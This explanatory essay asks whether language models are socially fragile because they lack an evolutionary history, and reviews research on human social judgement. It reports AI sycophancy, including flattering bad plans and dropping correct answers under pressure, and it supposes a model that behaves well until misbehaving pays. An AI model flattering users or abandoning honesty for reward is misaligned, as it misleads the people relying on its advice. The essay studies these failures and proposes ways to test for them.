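# Does lacking an evolutionary history make AI systems socially fragile?

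## What is the argument, and what failures would it predict?

Language models are AI systems that developers train to predict text and then adapt to converse or to act. People ask them for advice on work, money and relationships, and companies deploy them as agents that deal with customers, colleagues and other AI systems. Some writers expect them to handle these social tasks badly because, unlike people, they don't descend from a long line of ancestors who had to get along with one another and guard against one another. We call this the missing-evolution argument.

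Suppose a woman shows an old friend her plan for a café and asks what he thinks. She means to leave her job and put her savings into it. The plan is bad because the rent alone is more than the café is likely to earn. He has to work out whether she wants him to check her figures or encourage her, and then how much he is willing to disappoint her to tell the truth. He also has to stand by his answer when she argues back, or when she returns a week later and asks him to guarantee a loan. Most adults have been through something like this, and few learned a procedure for handling it.

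Social competence means acting well among other agents: understanding them, weighing conflicting social aims, and continuing to do so when conditions change or others try to exploit it. The friend faces a social trade-off, a choice in which serving one social aim (honesty) undermines another (kindness). Fragility means performing well in familiar cases but failing under small changes, pressure or long use. An adviser is fragile if they spot the flaws in the café plan but praise the same figures when the business is a bakery. An adviser who praises every plan is bad but not fragile, because they perform badly even in familiar cases.

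Now suppose the woman asks a language model instead. One likely failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Her reaction may not correct it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues showing that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their personal relationships, which is one reason the behaviour could persist.

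### Selection and training

Natural selection is the spread of inherited traits whose bearers leave more offspring. The behavioural economist Lionel Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, divides it into random mutation, a noisy process of selection, and the reproduction of whatever survives. The process has a direction, although nothing plans it. Good judgement about whom to trust, for example, would become more common if people who had it raised more children and those children inherited some of it.

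A language model instead begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human text. It learns by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce its error. After each batch of text, the procedure calculates how the error L would change if a parameter θ were slightly larger, then replaces θ with θ − η(∂L/∂θ), where η is a small step size. It does this for billions of parameters at once. Selection, by contrast, has to work through a compact genome, a difference that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

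Post-training is the later training on examples, on human or automated ratings, and on task rewards. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers then freeze the parameters. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that a language model does not learn from the prompts it receives. It can use the conversation so far as input, but the conversation does not change its parameters.

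### The premises

Set out in steps, the missing-evolution argument runs as follows.

1. Long natural selection among cooperators and rivals tuned human social judgement.
2. AI systems had no such tuning.
3. Nothing in their training replaces it.
4. Therefore AI systems will fail socially in situations where people do not.

Several sources support the claim about human ancestry. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that early hominids who competed in tribal politics benefited from modelling the minds around them because it helped them tell a friend from someone about to betray them. They call this a guess. *Against Coercion* (2026) reports a related view from evolutionary ethics, that the human moral sense solved the problem of how small groups of clever primates, whose children need years of care, could cooperate.

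The claim that AI systems had no such tuning is close to true by definition, but it needs careful wording. Heylighen notes that reinforcement learning is itself a kind of selection, in which successful responses become more frequent and unsuccessful ones fade. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, Mounk and Wright, a visiting professor of science and religion, discuss the idea that training a language model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning. The defensible premise is therefore the narrower one that AI systems went through a selective process, but their ancestors' survival did not depend on how they treated their neighbours.

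The argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing in training replaces selection, and the objections focus on this claim. Heylighen denies that AI systems have inherent values, but also holds that language models absorb human values implicitly from the text they learn to predict. *Against Coercion* raises the possibility that some norms are stable strategies for any intelligent social being, so artificial agents could arrive at them without human ancestors, provided that they live in a society where cooperation still benefits them. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) suggests that studying how biological agents evolved could help make AI more human-like. If he is right, engineers might deliberately copy some of what selection produced, and the premise would describe a limit of today's training methods, not a permanent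 one.

Even someone who grants all three premises can resist the conclusion, because the origin of a capacity does not settle how well a substitute works. The best example comes from Yudkowsky and Soares themselves. Human arms are full of blood for reasons related to what evolution could easily build, but robot arms work without it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to warn that an AI system may get its work done without anything like human kindness. The comparison also weakens the missing-evolution argument, since such a system would hardly be failing at social tasks, though it may be worrying on other grounds.

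The conclusion also compares AI systems with people. It concerns situations "where people do not" fail, but people do flatter their friends, fall for swindlers and sell bad loans. A record of a model doing any of these things can't test the conclusion without evidence of how people behave in the same situation.

### Karpathy's two lists

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasts the pressures that formed animal minds with those that form language models. On the animal side he lists an embodied self that has to stay alive in a dangerous world, strong drives for status and dominance, and a large share of brainpower devoted to social life: bonding, coalitions, telling friend from foe, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend).

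His list for language models begins with the imitation of human text, which he thinks supplies most of the training signal. The second item is reinforcement learning on sets of problems, which encourages a model to guess what task it is in and how to collect the reward. The third is large-scale A/B testing, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and keeps the version that brings more of them back each day. He traces sycophancy to this testing, writing that such a model "deeply craves an upvote from the average user". He calls the whole process "commercial evolution".

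Karpathy also gives a reason to expect uneven performance. Animals face many tasks at once, some set by opponents looking for a weakness, and he says failing at any of them means death. A language model isn't eliminated for failing at a task such as counting the letters in "strawberry", which is his example.

*The space of minds* is a short essay that contains no data and compares no particular models, and its word "craves" is a figure of speech. Its claim about death is too strong, because animals survive most of their mistakes and selection works on average differences in the number of descendants. Karpathy's argument needs only the weaker claim that when rivals can exploit a gap in an animal's judgement, animals with that gap will tend to leave fewer young, and the gap should narrow over many generations. Karpathy also concedes that language models remain rooted in animal intelligence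 because they have been trained on so much of what humans have made.

Heylighen reaches a similar conclusion from biology. He argues that technologies survive by being useful to their users, so the selection pressure on AI systems favours submission and, at worst, sycophancy. He finds this partly reassuring, since nothing in such a history would produce a wish to dominate. But he worries about chatbots confirming users' unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions, and he cites cases that ended in psychosis or suicide. In both accounts, AI systems have been selected for something other than living well in a group. That makes the argument easier to test, because it predicts the direction of the errors.

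### Three versions of the conclusion

"AI systems will fail socially" can mean quite different things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

On the incomprehension version, the system cannot understand social situations at all. Asked about the café, it misses that the woman has already signed the lease and is frightened. *Human Values Are Contingent* gives a reason to expect this failure. A person can use their own brain as a template for guessing what goes on in another's, while an AI system has to learn a model of creatures unlike itself from scratch. It may still succeed. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) leave the matter open in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI. They list forces that shape human social reasoning and that AI does not naturally experience, including reputation, the risk of ostracism, physical harm and mortality,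 and they ask whether the benefits of theory of mind are possible without the conditions that produced it in people.

The fragility version of the argument accepts that the system understands social situations but predicts that this understanding will fail when the situation changes. The system would handle the café well and then make mistakes in the bakery. Page describes an extreme case in old video games, whose characters follow a library of prepared responses and get stuck in loops when something happens that the designer did not foresee. Language models don't work from such a library, but Yudkowsky and Soares make what they call a wild guess that the models of 2024 were large collections of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structure among them. Heylighen's account of organisms suggests what might be missing. He argues that evolution built up layers of partly independent checks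 on behaviour and weeded out organisms that went wrong systematically. One such check makes an animal spit out a bitter berry. A single score for good answers provides no comparable backup when the score is wrong.

In the missing-motive version, the system understands the situation, even under pressure, but lacks whatever restrains people. It can see that the plan will ruin the woman and still praise it, because praise gets a high rating. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system can predict and imitate friendly behaviour without being friendly, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk. Writers disagree about what would be missing. One candidate is what Steven Byrnes calls Approval Reward, a proposed innate reward that people get when others approve of them or when they imagine that approval. This version is the hardest to test, because the system may behave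 well until it has something to gain by misbehaving.

### Five predictions

The writers above give many reasons but few tests. We derived the predictions below from the premises, and testing each one requires a comparison group of people doing the same task.

1. Small changes will cause sharp drops in performance. An experimenter takes a conversation that the model handles well and alters something that should not matter, such as the name of the friend, the type of business, or the amount of idle chat before the question. People's judgements should stay roughly where they were, and the model's should not. If both shift by the same amount, the prediction has failed.

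2. The model will over-weight one value, and the training signal will show which one. Ratings that favour warm replies should produce too much agreement. Rewards for finished tasks should produce too little care for whoever stands in the way. Errors that scatter evenly, with needless harshness as common as flattery, would count against the prediction.

3. The model will defend itself poorly against exploiters. Selection among rivals punished the gullible, on this view, while no chatbot ever went hungry after a bad bargain. Someone who lies, pleads or just keeps asking should therefore get concessions from a model that most people would refuse.

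4. Restraint will lapse when reward points the other way. Suppose that the adviser now earns a commission on the café loan. Some people will sell it to her and others will balk. An experimenter can leave everything else alone and raise the commission, to see whether the model's honesty gives way sooner than theirs.

5. Every copy will fail in the same way. Copies of a model share all their parameters, whereas people differ in genes, upbringing and temper. A trick that works on one copy should work on nearly all of them, while a confidence trickster has to size up each new victim.

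These failures bear on different versions of the conclusion. The fragility version predicts sharp drops after small changes, and the missing-motive version predicts lapses in restraint. A model that falls for exploiters could fit either version, or it could have failed to recognise the exploiter. To check for incomprehension, an experimenter can ask the model, in a separate conversation, to describe what the exploiter is doing. If it answers correctly but still gives way in the live exchange, failure to understand is an unlikely explanation.

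The prediction about copies is the weakest evidence of the five, because copying alone would explain it. Failures that recur in models from different companies would be more interesting. In the 2023 experiment *FlipFlop*, for example, researchers let a model answer a question and then asked "Are you sure?" The challenge lowered performance in all ten models they tested, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). The sample is small and now old, and people also abandon correct answers when someone doubts them. But this is the right kind of test, because only the social pressure changes while the facts of the question stay the same.

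Over-weighting has the most developed explanation, and it concerns agreement. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to conflate supporting a person with endorsing what the person believes, which people usually keep separate. In the café case, this is the difference between sympathizing with the woman's hopes and approving of her rent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* finds a less uniform pressure. It examined three collections of human preferences between AI answers and graded how far each answer validated the user, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreement was appropriate. A good test of the over-weighting prediction should therefore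 check whether a model flatters most on the subjects, and with the kinds of user, where raters most rewarded flattery, rather than count every agreement as a fault.

### Rival explanations

Even if all five predictions came true, at least three explanations other than the lack of an evolutionary history would account for much of the same behaviour.

The simplest explanation is that current systems make social mistakes for the same reason they once made arithmetic mistakes, which is immature capability, and that the gap will close as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the differences between AI systems and evolved minds run deep, observed in August 2025 that that year's models seemed less shallow than those of 2024, which seemed less shallow than those of 2023. Researchers could check this explanation by giving successive models the same kind of social test. If sharp drops in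 performance become rare as general ability rises, and nobody has added anything that resembles life in a group, then the missing history was not a barrier. The test items have to be new each time because developers can patch a well-known failure, and the patch may look like general progress.

Training incentives are a closer rival explanation, because the over-weighting prediction is also that errors will lean the way the training signal pushed. Sycophancy alone therefore cannot decide between the two. Developers could test them by changing the reward and leaving the rest of the training as it was. If a better reward produces an adviser who is honest, tactful and steady under pressure, the old reward was the problem. The missing-evolution argument becomes more plausible if every new reward produces a new imbalance, such as bluntness that becomes cruelty.

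So far, researchers disagree about which stages of training produce sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how training on human preferences can amplify it. Human raters sometimes favour answers that accept the user's premise, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward agreement. Training the assistant with that reward model then amplifies agreement, even with false premises. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three families of open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose makers publish a saved copy after each stage. Sycophancy appeared to arise mainly in pretraining and in supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates example answers. Training on preferences played a secondary role. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* records a similar conflict in older work. Perez and colleagues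 reported sycophancy in pretrained models in 2023, but the blogger nostalgebraist could not reproduce it in OpenAI models that had not been post-trained.

Measuring each stage directly is better evidence than a plausible mechanism, at least for the three model families. Commercial products could still differ, because their makers can also optimise them against the reactions of many users. If the result holds up, it is a problem for the argument from ancestry as well as the incentive account. Flattery that is already present after pretraining may well come from flattery in the human-written text, in which case a lack of human ancestry would explain little.

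The remaining rival explanation is that the fragility comes from how people deploy the models, without lasting memory, a body, or anything of their own to lose. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, observes that for most of human history only living beings that could be hurt and that persisted through time could converse fluently, and that current conversational models do so without these properties. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the models of 2024 to people with a form of amnesia who keep their old knowledge but forget what they were told yesterday. An adviser with that condition never meets the woman again after the café has closed.

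If deployment causes the failure, changing the deployment should change the failure, even if the model stays the same. An experimenter can give a model a record of past dealings and a name that others recognise, and let those others refuse to deal with it after it betrays them. The reverse experiment, which is just as useful and probably cheaper, puts people in the model's position. They answer strangers by text, anonymously and only once, with no way to learn what became of their advice. If they start to flatter and give in as often as the model does, their evolutionary history has not protected them.

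Memory is easy to add in such an experiment, but stakes are harder. People care about losing a good reputation, and on the missing-evolution argument, natural selection is the reason they care. A model's reputation score is a number in its input, and whether it affects the model's behavior depends on how training shaped the model's response to such numbers. If adding memory and reputation makes a model behave better, the conditions of its deployment were at least part of the problem. If it doesn't, the result is consistent with both a missing evolutionary history and a training process that gave the model no reason to respond to its reputation, and only a further experiment on training could distinguish them.

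## How did natural selection shape the way people handle social trade-offs?

The argument that AI systems are socially fragile because they lack an evolutionary history starts from the claim that natural selection tuned human social judgement. Evolutionary psychologists have proposed specific mechanisms for this tuning, such as an internal weight on each acquaintance's welfare or a low threshold for suspecting a cheat, and tested the predictions that follow. Several of these proposals describe people's choices well. But the argument also depends on natural selection having produced the mechanisms, which is much harder to show.

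### Why motives, and not rules or a single goal

Page explains human motivation by imagining evolution as a designer building an agent to cope with a varied environment. The designer can't list the right response to every situation, because situations that look alike differ in countless details, some of which change the best action. In the café case, the rule "always tell a friend the truth about her plans" works until he learns that she has already signed the lease. It would then be more useful to discuss how to get out of it.

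The designer could instead give the agent only the ultimate goal and let it calculate how to achieve it. An evolved organism would then estimate how each possible action would affect its reproductive success and choose the best one. Page thinks this would be absurdly demanding and probably beyond any nervous system. During the conversation, the friend would have to forecast how a frank remark about rent would affect his alliances, his income and his children's prospects over forty years.

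People have a collection of motives, each aimed at something that tended to accompany reproductive success. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of taste. Our ancestors had to eat before they were clever, and genes could link taste buds to an existing reward system more easily than they could link rewards to a concept like nutrition. Yudkowsky's older essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness (reproductive success counted through relatives as well as one's own offspring) before the twentieth century. People also feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms, which they might if their brains pursued fitness directly.

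Social motives seem to work in the same way. Affection for friends, fear of disgrace and resentment of cheats give people quick guidance in situations their ancestors never met. But these motives can conflict. The friend in the café wants to spare the woman's feelings and also wants her to keep her savings. Neither wish includes a rule for overriding the other, so a mind with many motives needs some way to weigh them.

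### How much another person counts

The welfare trade-off ratio is a proposal about how people weigh their own interest against someone else's. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, write it as λ in the formula

u = w_s + λw_t

where w_s is what the person choosing receives, w_t is what the other person receives, and u is how much the chooser values the outcome. At a ratio of 1, the other's gains count as much as one's own. At 0 they don't count at all, and below 0 the chooser would pay to do the other harm. It follows that a person helps when λ × b > c, where b is the benefit to the other and c is the cost of providing it.

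Suppose a man's ratio towards a friend is 0.6, and he can give up some money so that the friend gets 10 dollars. The friend's gain is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 dollars to him, so he will give up 5 dollars but not 7. If his ratio towards a stranger is 0.1, he will give up no more than 1 dollar to get the stranger the same 10 dollars.

Researchers measure the ratio by finding the point at which people stop choosing money for someone else and start choosing money for themselves. *Why Motive Matters* (Williams, Votruba and Eagle, 2025) describes a method in which participants choose between 10 dollars for a friend and 5 for themselves, then between 10 and 10, then between 10 for the friend and 15 for themselves. Someone who gives up the 5 dollars but keeps the 10 has a ratio between 0.5 and 1. Qi and colleagues instead used a slider that changes both payoffs at once, so one setting gives the ratio.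 Their participants named ten people they knew, from family to adversaries, and ranked them by closeness. Among the 30 participants who passed the attention checks, the mean ratio was 0.86 towards the closest person and −0.86 towards the most distant. In these hypothetical choices, participants would on average have given up about 86 cents to take a dollar from the most distant person.

The proposal is that the mind computes these ratios and uses them to make choices, though they might only summarise choices made in some other way. If the proposal is right, people's choices should be consistent. A woman who gives up 5 dollars so that a friend gets 10, but refuses to give up 3 dollars for the same result, has no single ratio. *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others* (2023) tested for consistency in hypothetical decisions by students in the United States and Argentina and by two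 groups of Amazonian forager-horticulturalists, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Tsimane of Bolivia. People in all four societies made consistent trade-offs, and in three they weighed categories of people, such as friends and acquaintances, differently. The Tsimane sample had only 23 people, so it adds little on its own.

A much larger study supports the link between the ratio and other behaviour. In *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies*, Sun, Spadaro and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 42,756 people to think of their closest friend, an acquaintance, a stranger or an enemy. Participants made choices about money, then rated how comfortable they would be with acts such as drinking from that person's water bottle. In every society, people with higher ratios were more comfortable with these acts, with an average correlation of 0.43. But the category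 also predicted comfort when the ratio was held constant. Sun and colleagues suggest that their short task measured the ratio imperfectly. They also suggest that relationships such as friendship involve a history and expectations that the ratio leaves out and, if so, one number per person is too simple.

Dislike of inequality complicates the measurement further. Many participants in the slider experiments chose the setting that gave both people the same amount. Qi and colleagues account for this by subtracting κ|w_s − w_t| from the formula, where κ is the strength of the dislike. Suppose the man with a ratio of 0.6 must choose between 5 dollars for himself and 10 for his friend. If κ is 0.2, keeping the money is worth 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 4 and giving it up is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 4, so he is indifferent. If κ were higher, he would keep the money, even though he cares about his friend just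 as much.

### Emotions as bargaining

People would do badly if they always gave someone's welfare the same weight relative to their own, because friends can become rivals and strangers can become useful. *How the mind makes welfare tradeoffs* (2016) proposes that the mind sets this ratio by combining several facts about the other person, including kinship, value as a partner in cooperation, and formidability (the ability to inflict harm). People also try to work out what ratio others apply to them. Quillien and colleagues (2023) found that people can do this from very little evidence and that their inferences are statistically reasonable. For example, if a woman treats you badly to save her child's life, you needn't expect her to do so when she has much less at stake.

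Sacrifices are informative for the same reason. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which one person waded into shark-infested shallows to collect crabs for the group and another broke a watch while picking strawberries. Both contributed equally to the shared food, but participants thought better of the person who had faced the sharks.

The recalibrational theory of anger builds on these inferences. In *Formidability and the logic of human anger*, Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009) propose that anger is a bargaining programme that starts when someone gives a person's welfare too little weight. The angry person threatens to do harm or withdraw benefits until the offender raises the ratio. Someone who takes a benefit b at a loss of c to you does so only if b > λc, so the act reveals a ratio below b/c. A neighbour who costs you 100 dollars to gain 10 has a ratio below 0.1, while one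 who gains 90 has a ratio below 0.9. For the same loss, people should therefore be angrier when the offender gains less, whereas a theory based on envy or unfair shares would predict the opposite.

In 23 experiments across six cultures, *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) found that people reported more anger when someone harmed them for a small benefit, and when the offender had targeted them specifically. *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations* (Righi and Silva Júnior, 2025) repeated the study with 225 Brazilians and found moderate to large effects in the same directions. Offenders' excuses also fit the theory. When they say "It did you very little harm", "I badly needed it" or "I didn't know it was yours", they are denying that they gave the victim's welfare too little weight relative to their own.

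Theorists in this tradition propose related functions for other social emotions. Gratitude raises a person's ratio towards someone who has shown an unexpectedly high ratio towards them. Guilt does the same after a person realises they gave too little weight to someone who matters to them, and it motivates them to make amends. Shame leads people to hide or limit discreditable information so that others don't lower their ratios towards them.

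The anger experiments asked people how they would feel about imagined offences, and three-quarters of the Brazilian sample were women, most of them with some university education. Other evidence concerns strength. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where the theory originated, argues that stronger men could do more harm under ancestral conditions and should therefore anger more easily. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* cites studies that found this pattern in American male students and a similar one among Aka hunter-gatherers. But a strong boy who gets his way by shouting has reason to keep shouting, so individual learning would produce the same correlation.

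If the theory is right, people stay considerate partly because anyone they slight can retaliate or leave. An AI adviser that can't do either has less bargaining power, no matter how well it understands that it has been insulted.

### Weighing one duty against another

The ratio covers conflicts between oneself and someone else, but many trade-offs are between duties to different people. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) describes a forager who has caught too few fish to feed his children and his sick brother. His neighbour has plenty but has given him only a little. He feels that it would be wrong to steal from her and wrong to neglect his brother. He could take none of her ten fish, three of them, or all ten. The amount that seems right should depend on how ill his brother is, how much the loss would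 hurt her, and whether he helped her last week.

Earlier experiments did not allow an intermediate answer like "three". In the trolley problem, participants must either push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers or let the workers die. The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes the difficulty of such cases to a conflict between an emotional response that rules out harming the man and deliberate reasoning about the number of lives saved. Cushman and Greene suggested that the demands of such processes are non-negotiable, so no compromise would ever feel right, but acknowledged that this idea was speculative and needed testing.

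Guzmán and colleagues tested this by asking participants which solution to a wartime dilemma they felt was morally right. Country A is certain to win a war against country B and must decide how to end it. If A doesn't bomb B's cities, 6 million soldiers will die. If it bombs them and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also compromise between these extremes. Each civilian killed saves 1.5 soldiers, so killing 2 million civilians would save 3 million soldiers.

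The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016 and paid them a dollar each. Each participant judged 21 versions of the war twice. The versions varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved per civilian, from 1.17 to 7. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

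Most participants (71%) compromised by choosing an intermediate solution in at least one round, and most of them did so repeatedly, which makes careless clicking an unlikely explanation. Participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers. Their judgements also depended on consent. The researchers fitted a formula to the average answers, using weights for civilians and soldiers that add up to 1. The civilians' weight was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

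The study's most demanding test was the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences (GARP), a standard of consistency from economics. It requires that a person's choices never imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that one option is both better and worse than another. For example, a hypothetical participant might spare 2 million civilians rather than save 6 million soldiers in one war, but save 4 million soldiers rather than spare 3 million civilians in another. If she prefers to save more people in either group, her first choice implies that sparing 2 million civilians is better than saving 4 million soldiers, and her second implies the opposite, so no stable set of weights can produce both choices.

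Across the 21 wars, a participant could commit up to 152 such violations. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61. A second set of simulated participants followed the real sample's pattern of answers to each war, but with each answer drawn separately, and had a median of 45. Among the real participants, 71% had no violations when neither group was willing, and 94% had seven or fewer. Always choosing the same extreme is automatically consistent, so consistency was harder for participants who compromised, but 59% of them also had no violations.

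Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a temporary "rightness function" for each situation, uses it to rank every conceivable solution, and picks the highest-ranked one available. They argue that conscious reasoning could not do this, because a participant would have to track up to 435 comparisons. They also argue that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that pass the test.

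The claim about rules seems too strong, because a perfect score doesn't prove that a particular person was weighing the two values. If every intermediate solution were available, someone who always split the difference, sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers, would also get a perfect score, because this rule gives the same answers as maximising the product of the two numbers. Participants as a group did more than split the difference, since they responded to the number of soldiers saved per civilian. Consistency isn't unique to morality either. The economists James Andreoni and John Miller applied the same axiom to gifts of money in 2002 and found that most people were consistent. The war study is good evidence that moral demands can be traded off, but weaker evidence for a separate moral system, and it provides little evidence of what people would do if the lives were real.

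### Reciprocity and cheats

The forager has a stronger claim on his neighbour's help if he helped her last week. Robert Trivers explained in 1971 how selection could favour help between unrelated individuals. Suppose that each time someone helps, the helper loses 5 and the recipient gains 10. If two people each help once, both end up 5 better off, but someone who never returns the help keeps the full 10. A single act of help benefits the helper on average only if the chance of a return is above one half, so selection favours helpers who can tell who will reciprocate. Trivers suggested that friendship, gratitude, guilt and moral indignation help regulate such exchanges. His model explains help between pairs better than contributions to large groups, in which a member can't punish one shirker by withholding help without also hurting everyone else.

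Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that reciprocity requires a specialised ability to detect cheats. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises the reasoning they think this involves: anyone who takes a benefit from another person owes that person whatever they asked for in return. Cosmides and Tooby tested the idea with a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In its abstract form, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants must say which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Usually fewer than a third give the right answer, A and 7. Most choose A alone or A and 4.

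Now suppose the rule is "If you borrow the van, you must fill the tank". Each card describes one person, and the visible sides read "borrowed", "did not borrow", "filled" and "did not fill". The correct choices are "borrowed" and "did not fill", and about two-thirds to four-fifths of people solved problems of this kind in Cosmides's experiments. People choose the same two cards when the rule is "If you fill the tank, you may borrow the van", although by textbook logic they should choose "filled" and "did not borrow". Cosmides took this as a sign that people were searching for cheats rather than applying general logic. *Adaptationism carves emotions at their functional joints* (Sznycer et al., 2017) treats cheater detection as one of many specialised systems, including others that deal with precautions, dangerous animals and other people's mental states.

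Several psychologists and philosophers interpreted the result differently. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had argued in 1985 that people learn a general scheme for permissions, which would explain how they solve the van puzzle without a special sensitivity to cheating. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the two puzzles aren't logically alike, because people have to judge whether a statement is true in the card puzzle and whether someone has met an obligation in the van puzzle. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people choose the cards that the wording makes relevant. The three researchers raised performance on problems that didn't involve cheating by making the counterexample easier to notice.

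Cosmides, Clark Barrett and Tooby replied in 2010 with experiments that kept a permission rule but changed the circumstances in which someone broke it. People found violations less often when the rule-breaker gained nothing or had acted by accident. A general scheme for permissions doesn't explain that drop, but the relevance account can, because an innocent mistake gives people less reason to look. The puzzle shows that people are good at looking for cheats, but it can't show whether they have a mechanism just for that.

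People who detect a cheat must still decide how to respond. Williams and colleagues describe a further estimate, association value, which is how much a continuing relationship with the offender is likely to be worth. People are inclined to repair the relationship when this value is high and to punish the offender when it is low. This would explain why someone might quarrel with a brother who stole from them but press charges against a stranger for the same theft.

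### Which mistake is cheaper

People often can't tell whether someone is cheating. Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory in 2000 to explain how people judge under this kind of uncertainty. According to the theory, when one of two possible mistakes is more harmful than the other, selection favours a bias towards making the less harmful one.

Suppose that a stranger offers to become the woman's partner in the café. If she turns down an honest partner, she loses an opportunity worth 1. If she accepts a cheat, she loses 20. Let p be the probability that he is a cheat. Accepting him costs p × 20 on average, and avoiding him costs (1 − p) × 1. Avoiding him is cheaper when

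p > (cost of false alarm) / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

which here is 1/21, or about 5%. If there is a 10% chance that he will cheat, accepting him costs 2.0 on average and avoiding him costs 0.9. She should treat him as a cheat even though he is probably honest. If she follows this policy with many such strangers, nine of every ten she turns away will have been honest, and she will still do better than if she had trusted them all.

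Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson pointed out in 2010 that this arithmetic applies to actions, not beliefs. The woman can correctly believe that the risk is 10% and still walk away. Selection would therefore favour cautious behaviour but need not favour an exaggerated belief that strangers are dishonest. Experiments that record only what people do can't show whether cautious people hold that exaggerated belief.

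The direction of the bias also depends on how much harm each kind of error did in ancestral groups, which nobody can measure. In simulations published in 2011, Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby applied similar reasoning to generosity. Their agents had to guess whether they would meet a partner again. An agent that wrongly expected no further meetings could lose a long and beneficial relationship, while one that wrongly expected to meet again would lose only one favour. The simulated populations evolved to be generous even when the evidence suggested a single meeting. Error management can therefore explain suspicion and trust equally well, and researchers can test it only if they estimate the harm from each error before they look at the bias.

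The bias may now be a poor guide where the consequences of a mistake have changed since it evolved. Williams and colleagues estimate that ancestral groups had between 25 and 200 people. In a group that small, a person wrongly accused of cheating would remain a neighbour. In a large city or an online market, a false accusation may do the accuser almost no harm, and a swindler can disappear.

### Manipulators and their targets

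Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that animals signal to change the behaviour of others to their own advantage, and only incidentally to inform them. Diana Fleischman, an evolutionary psychologist writing in Nautilus, explains their view with an example from mice. When a pregnant female smells an unfamiliar male, her body ends the pregnancy and she can soon conceive with him. This may limit her losses, but Dawkins notes that the male can also be seen as manipulating her reproductive timing. Where such manipulation harms its targets, selection favours targets that resist it, and then manipulators that can overcome the resistance. The result is an arms race like the one between cheetahs and gazelles.

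The main difficulty is that if signals did receivers more harm than good on average, selection would favour receivers who ignored them, and senders would no longer benefit from signalling. Krebs and Dawkins accounted for this in a 1984 revision, where they paired manipulation with mind-reading by receivers and predicted quieter signals that take less effort to produce when both sides benefit.

Fleischman also argues that competition did more than cooperation to develop the human ability to understand other minds, because cooperators make it easy for others to guess what they want. Ants and naked mole rats cooperate closely but aren't known for their intelligence. But people who cooperate don't always make clear what they want. The friend in the café wants to help but still has to work out whether the woman is asking for criticism or encouragement.

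Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five colleagues applied the same reasoning to human speech in 2010. People depend on what others tell them, but this would do them more harm than good if they believed everything. Sperber and his colleagues proposed that humans have a set of checks, which they called epistemic vigilance. Some apply to the message, such as whether it fits with what the listener already believes, and others to the speaker, such as whether she is competent and whether she has a reason to mislead. Someone who hears that the café's street is about to become fashionable might compare the claim with the empty shops he passed, and then recall that the speaker owns the building. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that these checks make people much less gullible than is commonly thought, and that most mass persuasion fails.

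Experiments on lying seem to contradict the idea that vigilant listeners keep communication honest. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined many studies in 2006 and found that people distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian argued in 2013 that listeners this bad at detecting lies can't be what keeps communication reliable, and that the main cause is the honesty of speakers. Sperber replied that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. A liar may go undetected in one conversation and still lose when the truth comes out, because listeners remember who misled them and tell others.

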